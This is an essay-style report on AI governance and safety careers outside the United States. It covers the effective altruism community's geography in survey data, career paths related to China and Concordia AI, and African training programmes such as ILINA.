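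Stretton also described the fellows as staff of the AI industry, which is misleading. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but AI companies and their investors now have a much larger political operation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million political action committees that began campaigning against AI laws in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one network. Election spending works differently from having staff in an office, so the sums don't show which group has more influence. However, the two groups often want opposite things.

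#### Attacks from the Trump administration

The critics of 2023 thought effective altruists were too close to the AI companies, but by September 2026 Trump administration officials were accusing them of trying to hold American AI back. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" seeking rules that could weaken the US against its competitors.

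In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. The movement is also an easy target for Republicans because about 70 per cent of its members lean left. 80,000 Hours describes a similar danger, in which people dismiss a risk because of who is worried about it.

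Horizon has tried to work with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows it had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, with others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Two months before the attacks, Horizon was still recruiting for the executive branch. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts in federal offices for people experienced in AI, cybersecurity and policy, and Horizon said it would place them as soon as possible.

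Some agencies may keep accepting fellows because they need the expertise, whatever officials post online, while others may decide that the association isn't worth the trouble. Horizon's next fellows start looking for hosts in April 2027, and the number who find one in the executive branch will be better evidence of agencies' willingness than the speeches. Until then, an American who has worked for an effective altruist organisation should expect questions about it, and would be wise to have a second option in Congress or at a think tank.

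### Advice for people outside the US

80,000 Hours addressed its 2019 guide to "a thoughtful American" and warned that some of the best long-term jobs might be much harder for non-Americans to get. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, a post from about 2020, was written because most of the movement's advice on AI governance had focused on the US. Its author stayed anonymous because, outside the movement, being seen as very strategic about a career can count against someone.

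The author still thought US national security policy was likely to have more impact than European policy, but saw moving to the US as uncertain and full of obstacles. For most Europeans, the more practical options were research, where nationality matters little, or government work at home. Contacts and expertise in Berlin don't help much with a job in Washington. For foreign policy, the author recommended starting in one's own national government, even for people who hoped to join an international body such as NATO, because national governments make most of the decisions there and moving from a ministry to an international body is easier than the reverse.

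Parts of the post are out of date. The author expected the best opportunity to influence European AI regulation to end once the EU adopted its law, and expected no major successor for 10 to 20 years. But if 80,000 Hours is right about implementation, some of the most useful work began when the AI Act passed, because officials then had to turn it into rules companies could follow. The author also said the comparison with the US might change if hundreds of effective altruists were working on American policy and very few on European policy. Horizon alone has since placed more than 80 people, though not all of them are effective altruists.

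A Nigerian or an Indonesian can use the reasoning in this post more easily than its list of jobs. A Nigerian has no right to work in Brussels, and the author admitted to knowing nothing about how the United Nations recruits. Information about that would have been more useful to either reader than advice about NATO. The advice to start with one's own government is sound in both countries, as is the general advice in 80,000 Hours' American guide, such as building contacts before an issue becomes urgent. The guide's lists of congressional committees are of little use to either reader.

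Technical governance research is one option that doesn't require US citizenship, and people can do much of it from anywhere. It deals with the technical questions that governments have to answer before they can regulate AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, planned a 2026 fellowship in this field that people could do remotely. The work suits computer scientists better than lawyers, and a computer scientist in Lagos or Jakarta would still need funding and someone to comment on drafts. Lagos has an advantage here because its nine-to-five day overlaps with London's by seven hours in the northern winter, compared with one hour for Jakarta.

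The other option is national policy. Nigeria and Indonesia can't regulate OpenAI, but they can decide how their own ministries use AI, fund research, and take a position on international agreements. A country could be the first to endorse a treaty against building AI far more capable than people, or could ban the development of the most advanced systems while allowing ordinary uses. A country where nobody was building those systems would lose little from such a ban. It would have little effect on companies in California unless other countries joined, but smaller countries have less industry lobbying to overcome than the US does.

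This last argument depends on the official sharing the fear behind it. An Indonesian minister may care more about fraud, jobs or access to chips, and a junior official who talks only about extinction may not last long in the ministry. An official who can also help with those problems is more likely to be involved when the government decides how to vote on a treaty. For a civil servant in Jakarta, that is a more realistic plan than spending a decade trying to qualify for a job in Washington. A graduate in Lagos with no government post has a harder choice, because remote research could start sooner but might depend on a foreign grant that runs out after a year.

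## Where effective altruists live: the 2024 survey

Many of effective altruism's employers are in London, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area, but most effective altruists live elsewhere. The best evidence on where they live is the EA Survey, which began in 2014 and is now run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The latest results are from 2024, when 2,078 people responded. Rethink Priorities planned the next full survey for 2026, but David Moss, who leads its survey work, had listed no results from it by June 2026.

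### Who answers the survey

In December 2024, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any contact with the community to take the survey. The main section took about ten minutes, and one respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity. About 29 per cent of respondents came from a direct email, 18.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent through Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many effective altruists read. Anyone could pass on the link. One local organiser asked how long the survey would stay open so they could plan how to get members to fill it in.

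Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody can draw a random sample of its members or check the results against a known total. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* describes a hidden and changing population in which many people don't respond to the survey, probably at different rates in different groups. In a random sample of 2,078 people, chance would usually move the American share by no more than about two percentage points. That margin doesn't account for people who never saw the survey link or ignored it.

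Language probably affects who responds. The invitation was posted in English on an English-language forum, and most writing about effective altruism is in English. Someone in São Paulo who follows effective altruism in Portuguese is less likely to come across the survey than someone equally interested in Leeds. The survey team also suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer, wherever they live.

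Estonia has about 1.4 million people but supplied 1.9 per cent of respondents, more than a quarter as many as Germany, which has about 60 times the population. Estonia may have an unusually active community, but the survey team warns that group leaders encouraging people to respond could inflate the figures for countries of that size.

### Countries of residence

Of the respondents, 34.4 per cent lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in the UK. Another 32 per cent lived elsewhere in Europe, including 7.0 per cent in Germany and 5.8 per cent in the Netherlands. The other 20 per cent lived outside the United States and Europe.

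That last figure, 20 per cent, makes the community look more international than it is. Canada (4.8 per cent of respondents) and Australia (3.9 per cent) account for 8.7 of the 20 percentage points. The other 11 or so cover New Zealand, Israel, Singapore and Japan as well as Africa, Latin America and most of Asia.

The survey team estimates that about 7 per cent of respondents, or roughly 145 people, live in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). About half of them live in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Those four countries have more than three billion people between them but supplied only about twice as many respondents as Estonia.

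A reader asked for separate results for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which would show whether effective altruists there differ in age, satisfaction or the causes they support. The team replied that it would think about how to do this, but that countries such as Brazil, China and Afghanistan might have little in common. With so few respondents, results for any single LMIC would also be very uncertain.

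### Representation compared with population

Dividing a group's share of respondents by its share of the world's population shows how well the survey represents it. A result of 1 means the two shares match. About 83 per cent of the world's people live in LMICs and 17 per cent in high-income countries.

| | Share of respondents | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMICs | 7% | 83% | 0.08 |
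| High-income countries | 93% | 17% | 5.5 |

Dividing the second ratio by the first shows that a person in a high-income country was about 65 times as likely to be among the respondents as a person in an LMIC. Because the 7 per cent is rounded, the true figure could be between about 60 and 70.

The survey could be missing many effective altruists in LMICs, but the gap with richer countries would still be large. If effective altruists in LMICs were half as likely to answer as those in richer countries, the gap in the actual community would be about 32 to 1. If they were a tenth as likely, it would still be more than 6 to 1. Language and low response rates could explain some of the gap, but they would have to cut responses from LMICs by a factor of 65 to explain all of it.

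World population is a crude comparison, though, because it includes children and many adults who never had a chance to go to university. Of the respondents who named a university, almost 80 per cent had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and most of those universities are in high-income countries. A comparison with English-speaking graduates alone would be more useful to an organisation deciding where to recruit, and would probably show a much smaller gap, but Rethink Priorities hasn't published one.

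The survey also covers effective altruists in general, many of whom have no interest in working on AI. Respondents in the UK and the rest of Europe gave AI risk a higher priority than those in the US and the rest of the world. The 7 per cent may therefore overstate the share of LMIC residents among effective altruists who want to work on AI. The survey also misses some people who work in AI governance but don't consider themselves effective altruists.

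### Countries of origin

The survey counts people by where they live, so someone who moved from Recife to London for a fellowship would count as a UK resident. This happens often enough to matter, since 34.1 per cent of respondents in the UK came from another country. The figure was 12.4 per cent in the US, around a third in Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and 62 per cent in Switzerland, most of them from Germany. Almost all respondents living in Poland were from Poland.

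In the 2022 survey, 1.8 per cent of respondents came originally from India, but less than half that share lived there. Of those who had left, the largest group lived in the US. Figures based on residence therefore understate how many effective altruists come from LMICs. Rethink Priorities hasn't published a total by origin for all LMICs, so the 65 to 1 gap can't be recalculated by origin.

The results don't show when or why people moved. Some may have left India for a job in the movement, while others may have gone abroad for a degree and first heard of effective altruism at an American university. An organisation trying to build a community in Delhi would want to know which is more common.

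### Hubs, engagement and local groups

London had 6.7 per cent of respondents, the most of any city, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7 per cent), Washington (3.8 per cent) and New York (3.3 per cent). The first three together had only about one in six respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 40 per cent of effective altruists lived in cities with fewer than ten other respondents.

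The most engaged respondents are more geographically concentrated than respondents overall. On the survey's five-point scale of self-reported engagement, 72 per cent of respondents in Oxford, 51 per cent in Washington and 49 per cent in London chose the top level. By region, the share was 41 per cent in the UK, 28 per cent in the rest of Europe, 24 per cent in the US and 25 per cent in the rest of the world.

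These figures partly reflect the opportunities people have. The top level is for people heavily involved in the community, such as those who lead a local group full time or work for an organisation aligned with effective altruism. Someone in Nairobi may care as much as someone in Oxford but have no such employer nearby. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* suggested that this and the difficulty of getting to conferences partly explain lower engagement outside the main countries.

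Access can't be the whole explanation, because the US has two of the three main hubs but its engagement was no higher than in the rest of the world. The US may have more casual followers, such as blog readers who give to charity but never go to an event. In countries with few effective altruists, casual followers may be less likely to hear about the survey, which would make the community there look more committed than it is.

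Living near the hubs doesn't seem to make people happier with the community. Average satisfaction was 6.9 out of 10 in the US and 7.0 in the UK, compared with 7.4 in the rest of Europe. This is probably partly because respondents in the US and UK have been involved for longer on average, and people who have been involved for longer tend to be less satisfied.

Respondents outside the US and UK were more likely to belong to a local group. Membership was 21.9 per cent in the US and 25.8 per cent in the UK, but between 40 and 80 per cent in many other countries. A high percentage may mean that a group is thriving, that its organiser got every member to respond, or that hardly anyone in the country knows about effective altruism except through the group. If Recife has no group, Luísa and others there who found the movement through a podcast could easily be missing from the Brazilian figures.

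### Changes since 2018

*EA Survey 2018 Series* provides the earliest figures in this comparison. The table gives the percentage of respondents living in the US and the UK.

| Year | US | UK | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36.3 | 16.2 | 52.5 |
| 2020 | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| 2022 | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| 2024 | 34.4 | 13.5 | 47.9 |

The combined share of the US and the UK fell by less than five points in six years. The share of respondents living outside the US, the UK, Germany, Australia and Canada changed more, rising from 22 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2020 and about 36 per cent in 2024. But the American and British share didn't fall between 2018 and 2020. The growth in those years came at the expense of Germany, Australia and Canada, whose combined share dropped from about a quarter to 16 per cent. Some of the countries that gained, such as the Netherlands, were also rich and European.

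Recent members are more geographically spread out than early ones. In the 2020 survey, between 85 and 91 per cent of the earliest members lived in the US or UK, compared with half or fewer of those who had joined since 2017. Rethink Priorities compared each joining year across several surveys and found no strong sign that this difference arose because early members elsewhere had dropped out. However, some early members may have moved to the US or UK after joining, which would make the movement's beginnings look more Anglo-American than they were.

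The spread to other countries seems to have slowed or stopped since 2022. The share of respondents living outside Europe and the US was 19 per cent that year and 20 per cent in 2024, a difference too small to mean much. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, about 1,500 more than the 2024 survey, so the number living outside Europe and the US fell from roughly 680 to 415. The community may have shrunk, or a smaller share of its members may have answered, and the survey can't show which.

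Changes in individual places are even harder to interpret. Several small countries have ranked in the top ten for effective altruists per person in one year and had no respondents in another. The survey team also warns that one energetic organiser can create what looks like growth in a city. Washington's share has risen since the early surveys, which would fit the movement's growing interest in policy, but the same caution applies.

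### How people found the movement

80,000 Hours reports that 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey said it was important in getting them involved in effective altruism. It was the most common answer, ahead of personal contacts at 45 per cent and the charity evaluator GiveWell at 34 per cent. Respondents could choose several answers and chose nearly four on average. Luísa, for example, whose friend sent her a podcast episode, could have chosen both 80,000 Hours and personal contact.

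The figure is probably somewhat high, because 80,000 Hours also sent many people to the survey. Excluding the respondents it referred lowers the share to 53 per cent, which is still the largest. But this also excludes some people who did get involved through 80,000 Hours, so the true share may lie between the two. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the organisation's importance had grown from about 20 per cent in 2014 to 50.7 per cent in 2020.

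Rethink Priorities hasn't published the 59 per cent broken down by country. When an Estonian organiser asked about local results, the survey team said that Estonia showed no very clear differences from other countries, based on 37 people. Nobody outside the team can tell whether 80,000 Hours matters more in Brazil because there may be few other ways in, or less because most of its material is in English.

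Sixty-five per cent of non-White respondents named 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent named the movement's online introductory courses, compared with 58 and 6 per cent of White respondents. This is weak evidence that online routes matter more to people far from the hubs. Many of the non-White respondents live in the US or UK, so the differences could have nothing to do with distance.

The survey opened about three months before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, so the 59 per cent figure comes from people who got involved under the old approach. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours would bring fewer people into effective altruism after the change, but guessed that it would, at least slightly. In the 2024 survey, 15.8 per cent had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. A member of the survey team guessed that this share would fall by less than 30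 per cent by the next survey, partly because about half of the people 80,000 Hours had brought in had found its material on their own.

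## China: advice for a country with its own AI industry

Few of the survey's respondents lived in China, but it is the only non-Western country for which 80,000 Hours has written a full AI career review. China has its own AI companies, research institutes and regulators, so people there could influence advanced AI without moving to London or Washington. The review, *China-related AI safety and governance*, is for them and for Westerners who want to specialise in China. It rates the path "sometimes recommended", meaning it is the best choice only for people who suit it especially well, and describes its own research as a shallow investigation.

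### Why China, and how many people already work on it

80,000 Hours argues that when a country slows down to make its AI safer, it alone bears the burden, but every country benefits. It therefore expects countries to do too little about the risks unless they coordinate, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Coordination between the US and China is the hardest to achieve and probably the most important. Their leaders disagree about values and government, and some scholars think conflict becomes more likely when a rising power catches up with a dominant one, though others dispute this.

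Coordination also requires people in China who take the risks seriously, and there are signs that some do. In 2023 China began requiring generative AI providers to carry out security assessments. In its 2025 governance framework, it acknowledged that people could lose control of AI and that AI could make biological and nuclear weapons easier to misuse. The review is now out of date. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, China and the US launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and a third version of the framework was out by September. Cooperation looks more feasible than it did a year ago, but one more specialist may make less difference if the two governments are already talking.

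80,000 Hours updated parts of its review in 2026, but its estimate of how many people work on coordination between China and the West dates from 2021. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI governance and that fewer than 10 per cent of them, or fewer than 100, worked on this coordination. It based the 10 per cent figure on an October 2021 count at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies. Three of their 60 staff, affiliates and fellows worked on China. At that rate of 5 per cent, the total could have been nearer 50.

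Neither number is much use now. GovAI alone had about 80 fellows in 2025, and a count at two Western organisations was never a good guide to how many people in China were doing similar work. The review also relies on 2019 figures for its claim that the US and China produce over 40 per cent of the world's GDP, and it still lists Google Brain as a leading lab, although Google merged it into DeepMind in 2023.

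80,000 Hours says that any one person who takes this path will probably have little impact. Four conditions have to hold for someone to make a large difference. They must be in the right place when important decisions come up, and have the judgement to improve them. AI must be as consequential as 80,000 Hours expects, and coordination must be possible but not something governments would have managed anyway. If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path because it thinks the impact would be very large in those cases, and because knowledge of China is useful in other careers.

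### Jobs in China and jobs about China

| Role | Possible employers | Main requirement or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a company | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI | Managers who already care about the risks |
| Safety research at a university | Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong | Papers in leading AI journals or conferences |
| Governance research in China | Tsinghua's policy institutes, government think tanks | Usually a degree from a top Chinese university |
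| Policy or compliance at a company | Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Real backing from the company's leaders |
| Research on China in the West | CSET, the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI | Mandarin, and for a few posts a security clearance |
| Translation | CSET, Stanford's DigiChina project, publishers | Few full-time posts |

80,000 Hours also suggests research on cooperation itself, such as how to build AI systems that can cooperate with one another and with people. This suggestion is the least specific to China, and 80,000 Hours admits it hasn't looked closely at who does such work there.

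Most of the Chinese companies 80,000 Hours names have done some safety work, such as testing whether people can trick a model into misbehaving. It warns, as it does about American companies, that a researcher who joins one might simply help it build more powerful AI sooner. The options are also changing quickly. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and isn't among the companies 80,000 Hours suggests.

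Chinese think tanks may offer a more direct way to influence policy than Western ones, because most of them have links to the government. One of Tsinghua's centres, for example, consists mainly of retired officials. The think tanks tend to prefer graduates in computer science or electronic engineering to humanities graduates, and a postgraduate degree in public policy helps. A Chinese student who wants to work on AI policy might therefore do better to study engineering first.

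Translation requires less seniority. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter, has pointed out that Western news about AI quickly appears in Chinese, while much less goes the other way. Someone with good Mandarin could start translating part time to help reduce that imbalance.

A large gap in the list is technology policy work inside the Chinese government, which 80,000 Hours hasn't investigated but says could be worth exploring for Chinese citizens. A graduate in Beijing who reads this review and the one on US government jobs will learn a lot about becoming a congressional aide, which they probably can't do, and almost nothing about joining a Chinese ministry.

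### Barriers in both directions

A person who works between China and the West needs both sides to trust them, and experience that helps on one side can count against them on the other.

A Westerner going to China has to learn the language first. According to 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide that goes back to 2018, a native English speaker needs about four times as long to learn Chinese as to learn most European languages. Learning to hold a conversation takes six to 18 months of full-time study, and learning formal written Chinese takes several years. The guide puts the cost of a year of classes and living in Beijing at $18,000 to $20,400.

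Citizenship matters most for jobs close to the Chinese state, which include most governance research. No published rule bars foreigners from jobs that involve sensitive government information, but 80,000 Hours thinks they are unlikely to get them, and China's State Secrets Law would put them at legal risk if they did. Technical jobs are more open to foreigners. In October 2025 China launched the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers stay longer and work more flexibly.

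Westerners who have worked in China may then find it harder to get government jobs at home. A US security clearance requires American citizenship, and close ties to China can rule out even citizens. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or regular contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. People have told 80,000 Hours that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government jobs. But time in China doesn't always prevent a government career. Matthew Pottinger spent seven years as a journalist there and later became US deputy national security adviser, and an American government scholarship for future federal employees lists China among its preferred destinations.

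Chinese nationals face barriers in the West and at home. Since September 2020, Britain has required students from China and some other countries to pass security vetting before postgraduate study in AI. American authorities have also examined Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely, and the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp rise in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify someone from certain public jobs, such as some police posts.

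Choosing an employer can matter as much as choosing a country. The US has placed trade restrictions on Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has done much to promote international cooperation on safety. Anyone who works for one of them may later find it harder to get a US security clearance or join a sensitive project with American partners. China has also imposed penalties, sanctioning Europe's leading think tank on China, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in March 2021.

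Some of these drawbacks wouldn't affect Luísa. As a Brazilian she can't get a US clearance anyway, so she wouldn't lose one by living in Beijing. 80,000 Hours also thinks coordination work often benefits from a mix of nationalities. She could apply for a year at Tsinghua or Peking University on a Schwarzman or Yenching scholarship, both of which accept foreigners. She would still need years of Mandarin, and the scholarships are extremely competitive.

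### Todd's case against hurrying to translate

In March 2018, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued against rushing to spread effective altruism in China, which is another way Westerners could try to influence AI there. Todd had lived in China for almost a year and had been researching effective altruism's prospects there. In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Todd and Tse (2018) had just recommended that some effective altruists become China specialists who could advise Western organisations. They thought at least ten of these specialists would be useful within a few years, and were not aiming to build a popular movement in China.

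Todd posted the article on translation four days after announcing that recommendation on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to the dates in EA Forum's *China*. The article's main argument was that first impressions last. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mostly about earning to give, although it had spent years saying otherwise. In China a mistake could be even harder to undo, because the government censors material and is wary of outside groups that try to organise the public. 80,000 Hours describes being blacklisted there as a nearly irreversible setback.

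A poor translation could also easily make a bad first impression. The literal Chinese for "effective altruism" suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was very close to the Chinese title of the video game Resident Evil. The arguments also needed adapting. A Chinese writer might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BCE, instead of Peter Singer. Advice to donate to charities in Africa would make little sense to readers in a country where few people give abroad.

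Todd also thought the English books were out of date, because they focused on charity and global health just as the movement was turning to catastrophic risks. Translating them would give Chinese readers views that their authors no longer fully held.

Todd's alternative was to find a few people who knew both the local culture and effective altruism, and let them build something of their own. Someone who puts in ten times the effort and uses it ten times as well does a hundred times as much good, so a handful of committed people could do more good than a large audience. The numbers are only illustrative, and the reasoning depends on organisers finding such people without first reaching a wider audience. Todd suggested waiting until a community had about 100 members before writing materials, then testing the materials privately before publishing them.

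#### Objections from organisers

The article drew 51 comments. One reader accepted the warning about mass media but thought it had little to do with translation, because leaders of small groups wanted texts in their own language to discuss with their members, not to broadcast. The reader also thought a good translation was less likely to distort the ideas than a version written by newcomers. Todd replied that in practice people who translated material tended to share it widely, and that they would translate it better after more conversations in person.

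A plan that relies on personal contact favours people who can already afford those conversations. A Czech organiser objected to the cost. On an academic salary alone, one conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income, even with a large discount. The organiser also suspected that people in the movement judged newcomers by their English and by whether their university was familiar.

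A Chinese reader living in the West, who broadly agreed with Todd, raised the most awkward objection. About ten years earlier, the reader's missionary friends had said that Chinese police closely watched their meetings and sometimes harassed them. If the authorities treat foreign social movements similarly, recruiting in private could be riskier than publishing an article. An old report about missionaries is thin evidence, but it challenges Todd's assumption that starting small and in person is the safe option.

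Todd had support from Germany and Switzerland, where organisers had translated popular books before more advanced material. An organiser there said journalists kept treating the movement as a way to choose charities, and that this was hard to correct.

#### What people did next

Todd's caution seems to have had an effect. A commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* (2023) wrote, apparently with some sarcasm, that it had delayed most Chinese translation for many years. Todd also thought the article had some influence. Todd later became more favourable to expansion and said the article might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, but still preferred to build a capable team of native speakers first and then invest heavily in it.

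Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was less hesitant about translation in general. *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022) invited people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism into languages other than English. Open Philanthropy made around 40 grants under this translation programme. In November 2023 it stopped funding part-time translators and asked for people or teams to translate full time, which is closer to what Todd had recommended.

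A few people cautiously organised groups in China anyway. A student started an effective altruism fellowship at NYU Shanghai in September 2022 and ran it for two semesters. In *Retrospective case study of community building landscape* (2024), the student describes carefully choosing names, meeting places and even the wording of emails. Another project has a page on the fundraising site Manifund, titled *ChineseEA Communities*. Its organisers stay anonymous because they think Chinese organisations are better off without visible ties to foreign platforms. Such secrecy may be sensible, but it makes the groups hard for newcomers to find.

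*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), written by someone who worked in China, argued that people there were willing to discuss AI safety but found effective altruism strange, so AI safety should quickly separate from the movement. A commenter who grew up in China disagreed, saying that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had received more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and that a few readers had written to say they were interested in AI safety or effective altruism. The paper also begged people never to translate a Harry Potter story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Another commenter replied that a translation already existed and had pretty good reviews.

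Nobody can control what volunteers translate, so Todd's advice could only limit organisations that chose to follow it. For AI, the dispute also matters less than it did in 2018. A Chinese reader can now read about the risk of losing control of AI in a Chinese-language government framework, without having heard of effective altruism. Career advice is harder to replace, because official documents don't explain which jobs would help.

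### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the newsletter, works on AI safety without trying to build an effective altruism movement. Its founder, Brian Tse, was Todd's co-author in 2018. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse describes starting out at Tsinghua and a chip company before becoming a policy affiliate of GovAI in Britain. Around 2019 Tse advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Tse then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write ethical principles, and founded Concordia at about that time.

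Concordia AI's staff advise government bodies, help companies write safety policies, and take part in committees that set national AI standards. They and Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, and a companion report covers tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Their international work includes forums for scientists and officials and reports in English about AI safety in China. In July 2026 Concordia published a new edition of its annual report on the subject and launched a second version of its platform for monitoring risks from leading models.

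Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) describes the organization as an independent social enterprise that isn't funded by any government or political group. The description doesn't name Concordia's funders. Even without government money, Concordia needs the Chinese government's goodwill for its work on standards.

The same description mentions supporting AI safety communities in China, but doesn't give the number of people trained or placed in jobs. In 2023 *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* called Concordia the only significant AI safety group in the country and said it worked only on building the field. The second claim is out of date, since Concordia also tests models, and it may have been unfair even in 2023. By autumn 2025 Concordia's own report counted about 31 groups in China that had published several safety papers. These groups could employ or supervise a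 Chinese graduate, and most of the work is in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

Concordia's documented links to effective altruism are through Tse. Besides the guide with Todd, Tse gave a talk on cooperation between China and the West while affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the movement published it. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse* page, Tse also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised authors on publishing in China. These links don't make Concordia an effective altruist organisation, but it resembles what Todd hoped for, since someone who knew both worlds built an institution suited to local conditions.

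### Chinese students abroad

In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that one of its marketing team's next projects would be "expanding reach to Chinese students in English-speaking countries". It gave no budget or target for the project and didn't explain the choice. At the time, it was scaling back its adverts and planned to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

The plan fits 80,000 Hours' earlier caution about China. The students already read English, so 80,000 Hours doesn't need to translate anything, and it can advertise to them without organising anything in China. Many could do the coordination jobs it recommends, where speaking both languages and having lived in both places is an advantage. Some will go home and tell others what they have learned.

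But these students are a select group, whose families or scholarships could pay for a foreign degree. They may also be less suited to some of the most influential jobs in China. The strongest candidates for its think tanks come from universities such as Peking, Tsinghua and Renmin, and time abroad can disqualify people from some public posts. A student who took a first degree at Tsinghua and then a master's in London might have the advantages of both, if Britain approved the master's.

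80,000 Hours will also need a different pitch, because an advert written for people who are already frightened of AI may not work on Chinese readers. In the podcast interview, Tse cited a survey in which around 80 per cent of Chinese students thought AI would do society more good than harm. In another survey, members of the Chinese public thought AGI could threaten human existence but wanted people to develop it anyway, because they expected to control the risks.

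The plan leaves out an engineering student at a provincial university in China who reads English slowly and has never been abroad, but who might still end up at DeepSeek or in a ministry. That student is more likely to hear about AI safety from a professor, an employer or a Chinese article than from 80,000 Hours, and may never learn that anyone gives career advice on it.

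## Africa: ILINA, AI Safety South Africa and programmes outside effective altruism

African countries mostly use advanced AI that companies elsewhere have built. A graduate in Nairobi or Cape Town therefore can't easily influence it from inside a local company, the way a graduate in Hangzhou might. They can study the risks, help a government decide how to handle imported AI, or go abroad. A few small programmes linked to effective altruism prepare people for this work and focus mainly on catastrophic risk. Other organisations, with different funders, teach AI governance as a question of rights, jobs and inequality.

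### The ILINA Program in Nairobi

The ILINA Program has run a seminar and a research fellowship for young Africans every year since 2022. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has law degrees from Strathmore University in Nairobi and from Harvard. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu* page, he is a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his research covers how Global South countries could help govern catastrophic risks from AI.

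The seminar lasts about twelve weeks. In 2024 students could attend in Nairobi or join online from elsewhere in Africa. The 2025 version, which Abungu set out in *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, started with how a computer works, so that law students could follow the rest. In the third week the class asked whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and whether people overstate that danger. Later classes covered AI companies' safety policies, audits, controls on computing power, and who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The last three weeks covered research skills, including how to choose a question and get the results noticed.

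Abungu told students that the classes would refer most often to the United States and the EU. A paper Abungu co-wrote on why Global South countries should care about advanced AI was optional reading. The focus on the United States and the EU is sensible preparation for a fellowship in London, because most of the companies and many of the rules are American or European. Someone who wants to work for a Kenyan ministry would need to learn much more elsewhere.

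Junior research fellows take the seminar, then spend at least 20 hours a week for several months on their own project, with a mentor. They must have an undergraduate degree or be about to finish one. The 2026 fellowship was remote, with occasional meetings in person, and had separate tracks for governance and technical research, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on effective altruism's opportunities board. A young lawyer in Accra could do it without getting a visa or moving, and could keep a part-time job.

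By early 2024, former ILINA participants had gone on to GovAI's fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. ILINA did not say how many people joined each one. Some researchers have also reached outside audiences while still at ILINA. Grace Chege, a junior research scholar there, spoke on a panel at the think tank Brookings in February 2025, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*.

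ILINA doesn't name its funders in its calls for applicants. It has asked for donations on Manifund, a fundraising site, which approved the project. The donations go through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American nonprofit that handles funds for other groups.

### How ILINA's topics changed

In 2024 ILINA covered much the same problems as effective altruism. It invited fellows to work on AI governance, technical AI safety, animal welfare, or pandemics and other biological risks.

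ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* suggested governance topics about preventing catastrophe. They included how existing law could help prevent an AI disaster, how to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk, and what those governments could do to influence how companies build AI. The topic of making governments more concerned assumes that they should be, which leaves out the question of whether a poor country could be right to worry about other things first.

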